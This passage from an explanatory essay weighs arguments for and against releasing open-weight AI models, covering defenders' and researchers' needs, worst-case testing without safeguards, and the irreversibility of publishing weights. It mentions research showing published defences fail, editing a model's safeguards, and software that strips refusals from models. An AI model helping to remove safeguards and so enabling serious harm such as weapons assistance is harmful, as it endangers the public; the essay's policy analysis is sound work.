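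Supporters of open weights reply that a company must weigh the benefits as well as the risk. Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines, adapt it to their systems and use it on data they can't send to an outside company. They also depend less on a few providers, who may refuse a request or cut off access during an incident. Tse and colleagues support this argument by citing the July 2026 announcement of an Open Secure AI Alliance by Nvidia and other companies.

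Researchers need the weights as well. Without them, Anthropic's team couldn't have measured what it takes to edit GLM-5.3, and Hossain and colleagues couldn't have shown that published defences fail. Research on how models work internally often requires the weights too. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open-weight model for themselves.

Models without refusals have legitimate uses. WXXI News reports that security researchers use them and that police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. A developer of software that removes refusals told the broadcaster that, without such software, a handful of companies would decide what is acceptable for everyone and only the powerful would have unrestricted models. This is a stronger argument for letting adults discuss unpleasant subjects than for publishing detailed help with biological weapons.

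Both sides can accept worst-case testing. If a model remains fairly harmless without its safeguards, it can go to defenders and researchers with little risk, and the developer can cite the test as evidence for releasing it. The two sides disagree about models that fail. Supporters of release have to show that defenders would gain more than attackers, which depends partly on what defenders can already use. A bank with access to a stronger closed model gains little from a weaker open one, while a small hospital without that access may gain a lot.

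Tse and colleagues say that the balance depends on whether defences improve faster than attackers gain new abilities, but they give no measurements of either. Given that uncertainty, one advantage of delaying release is that a developer can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are out. The disadvantage is that attackers may get similar abilities from another company's model while defenders are still waiting for this one.
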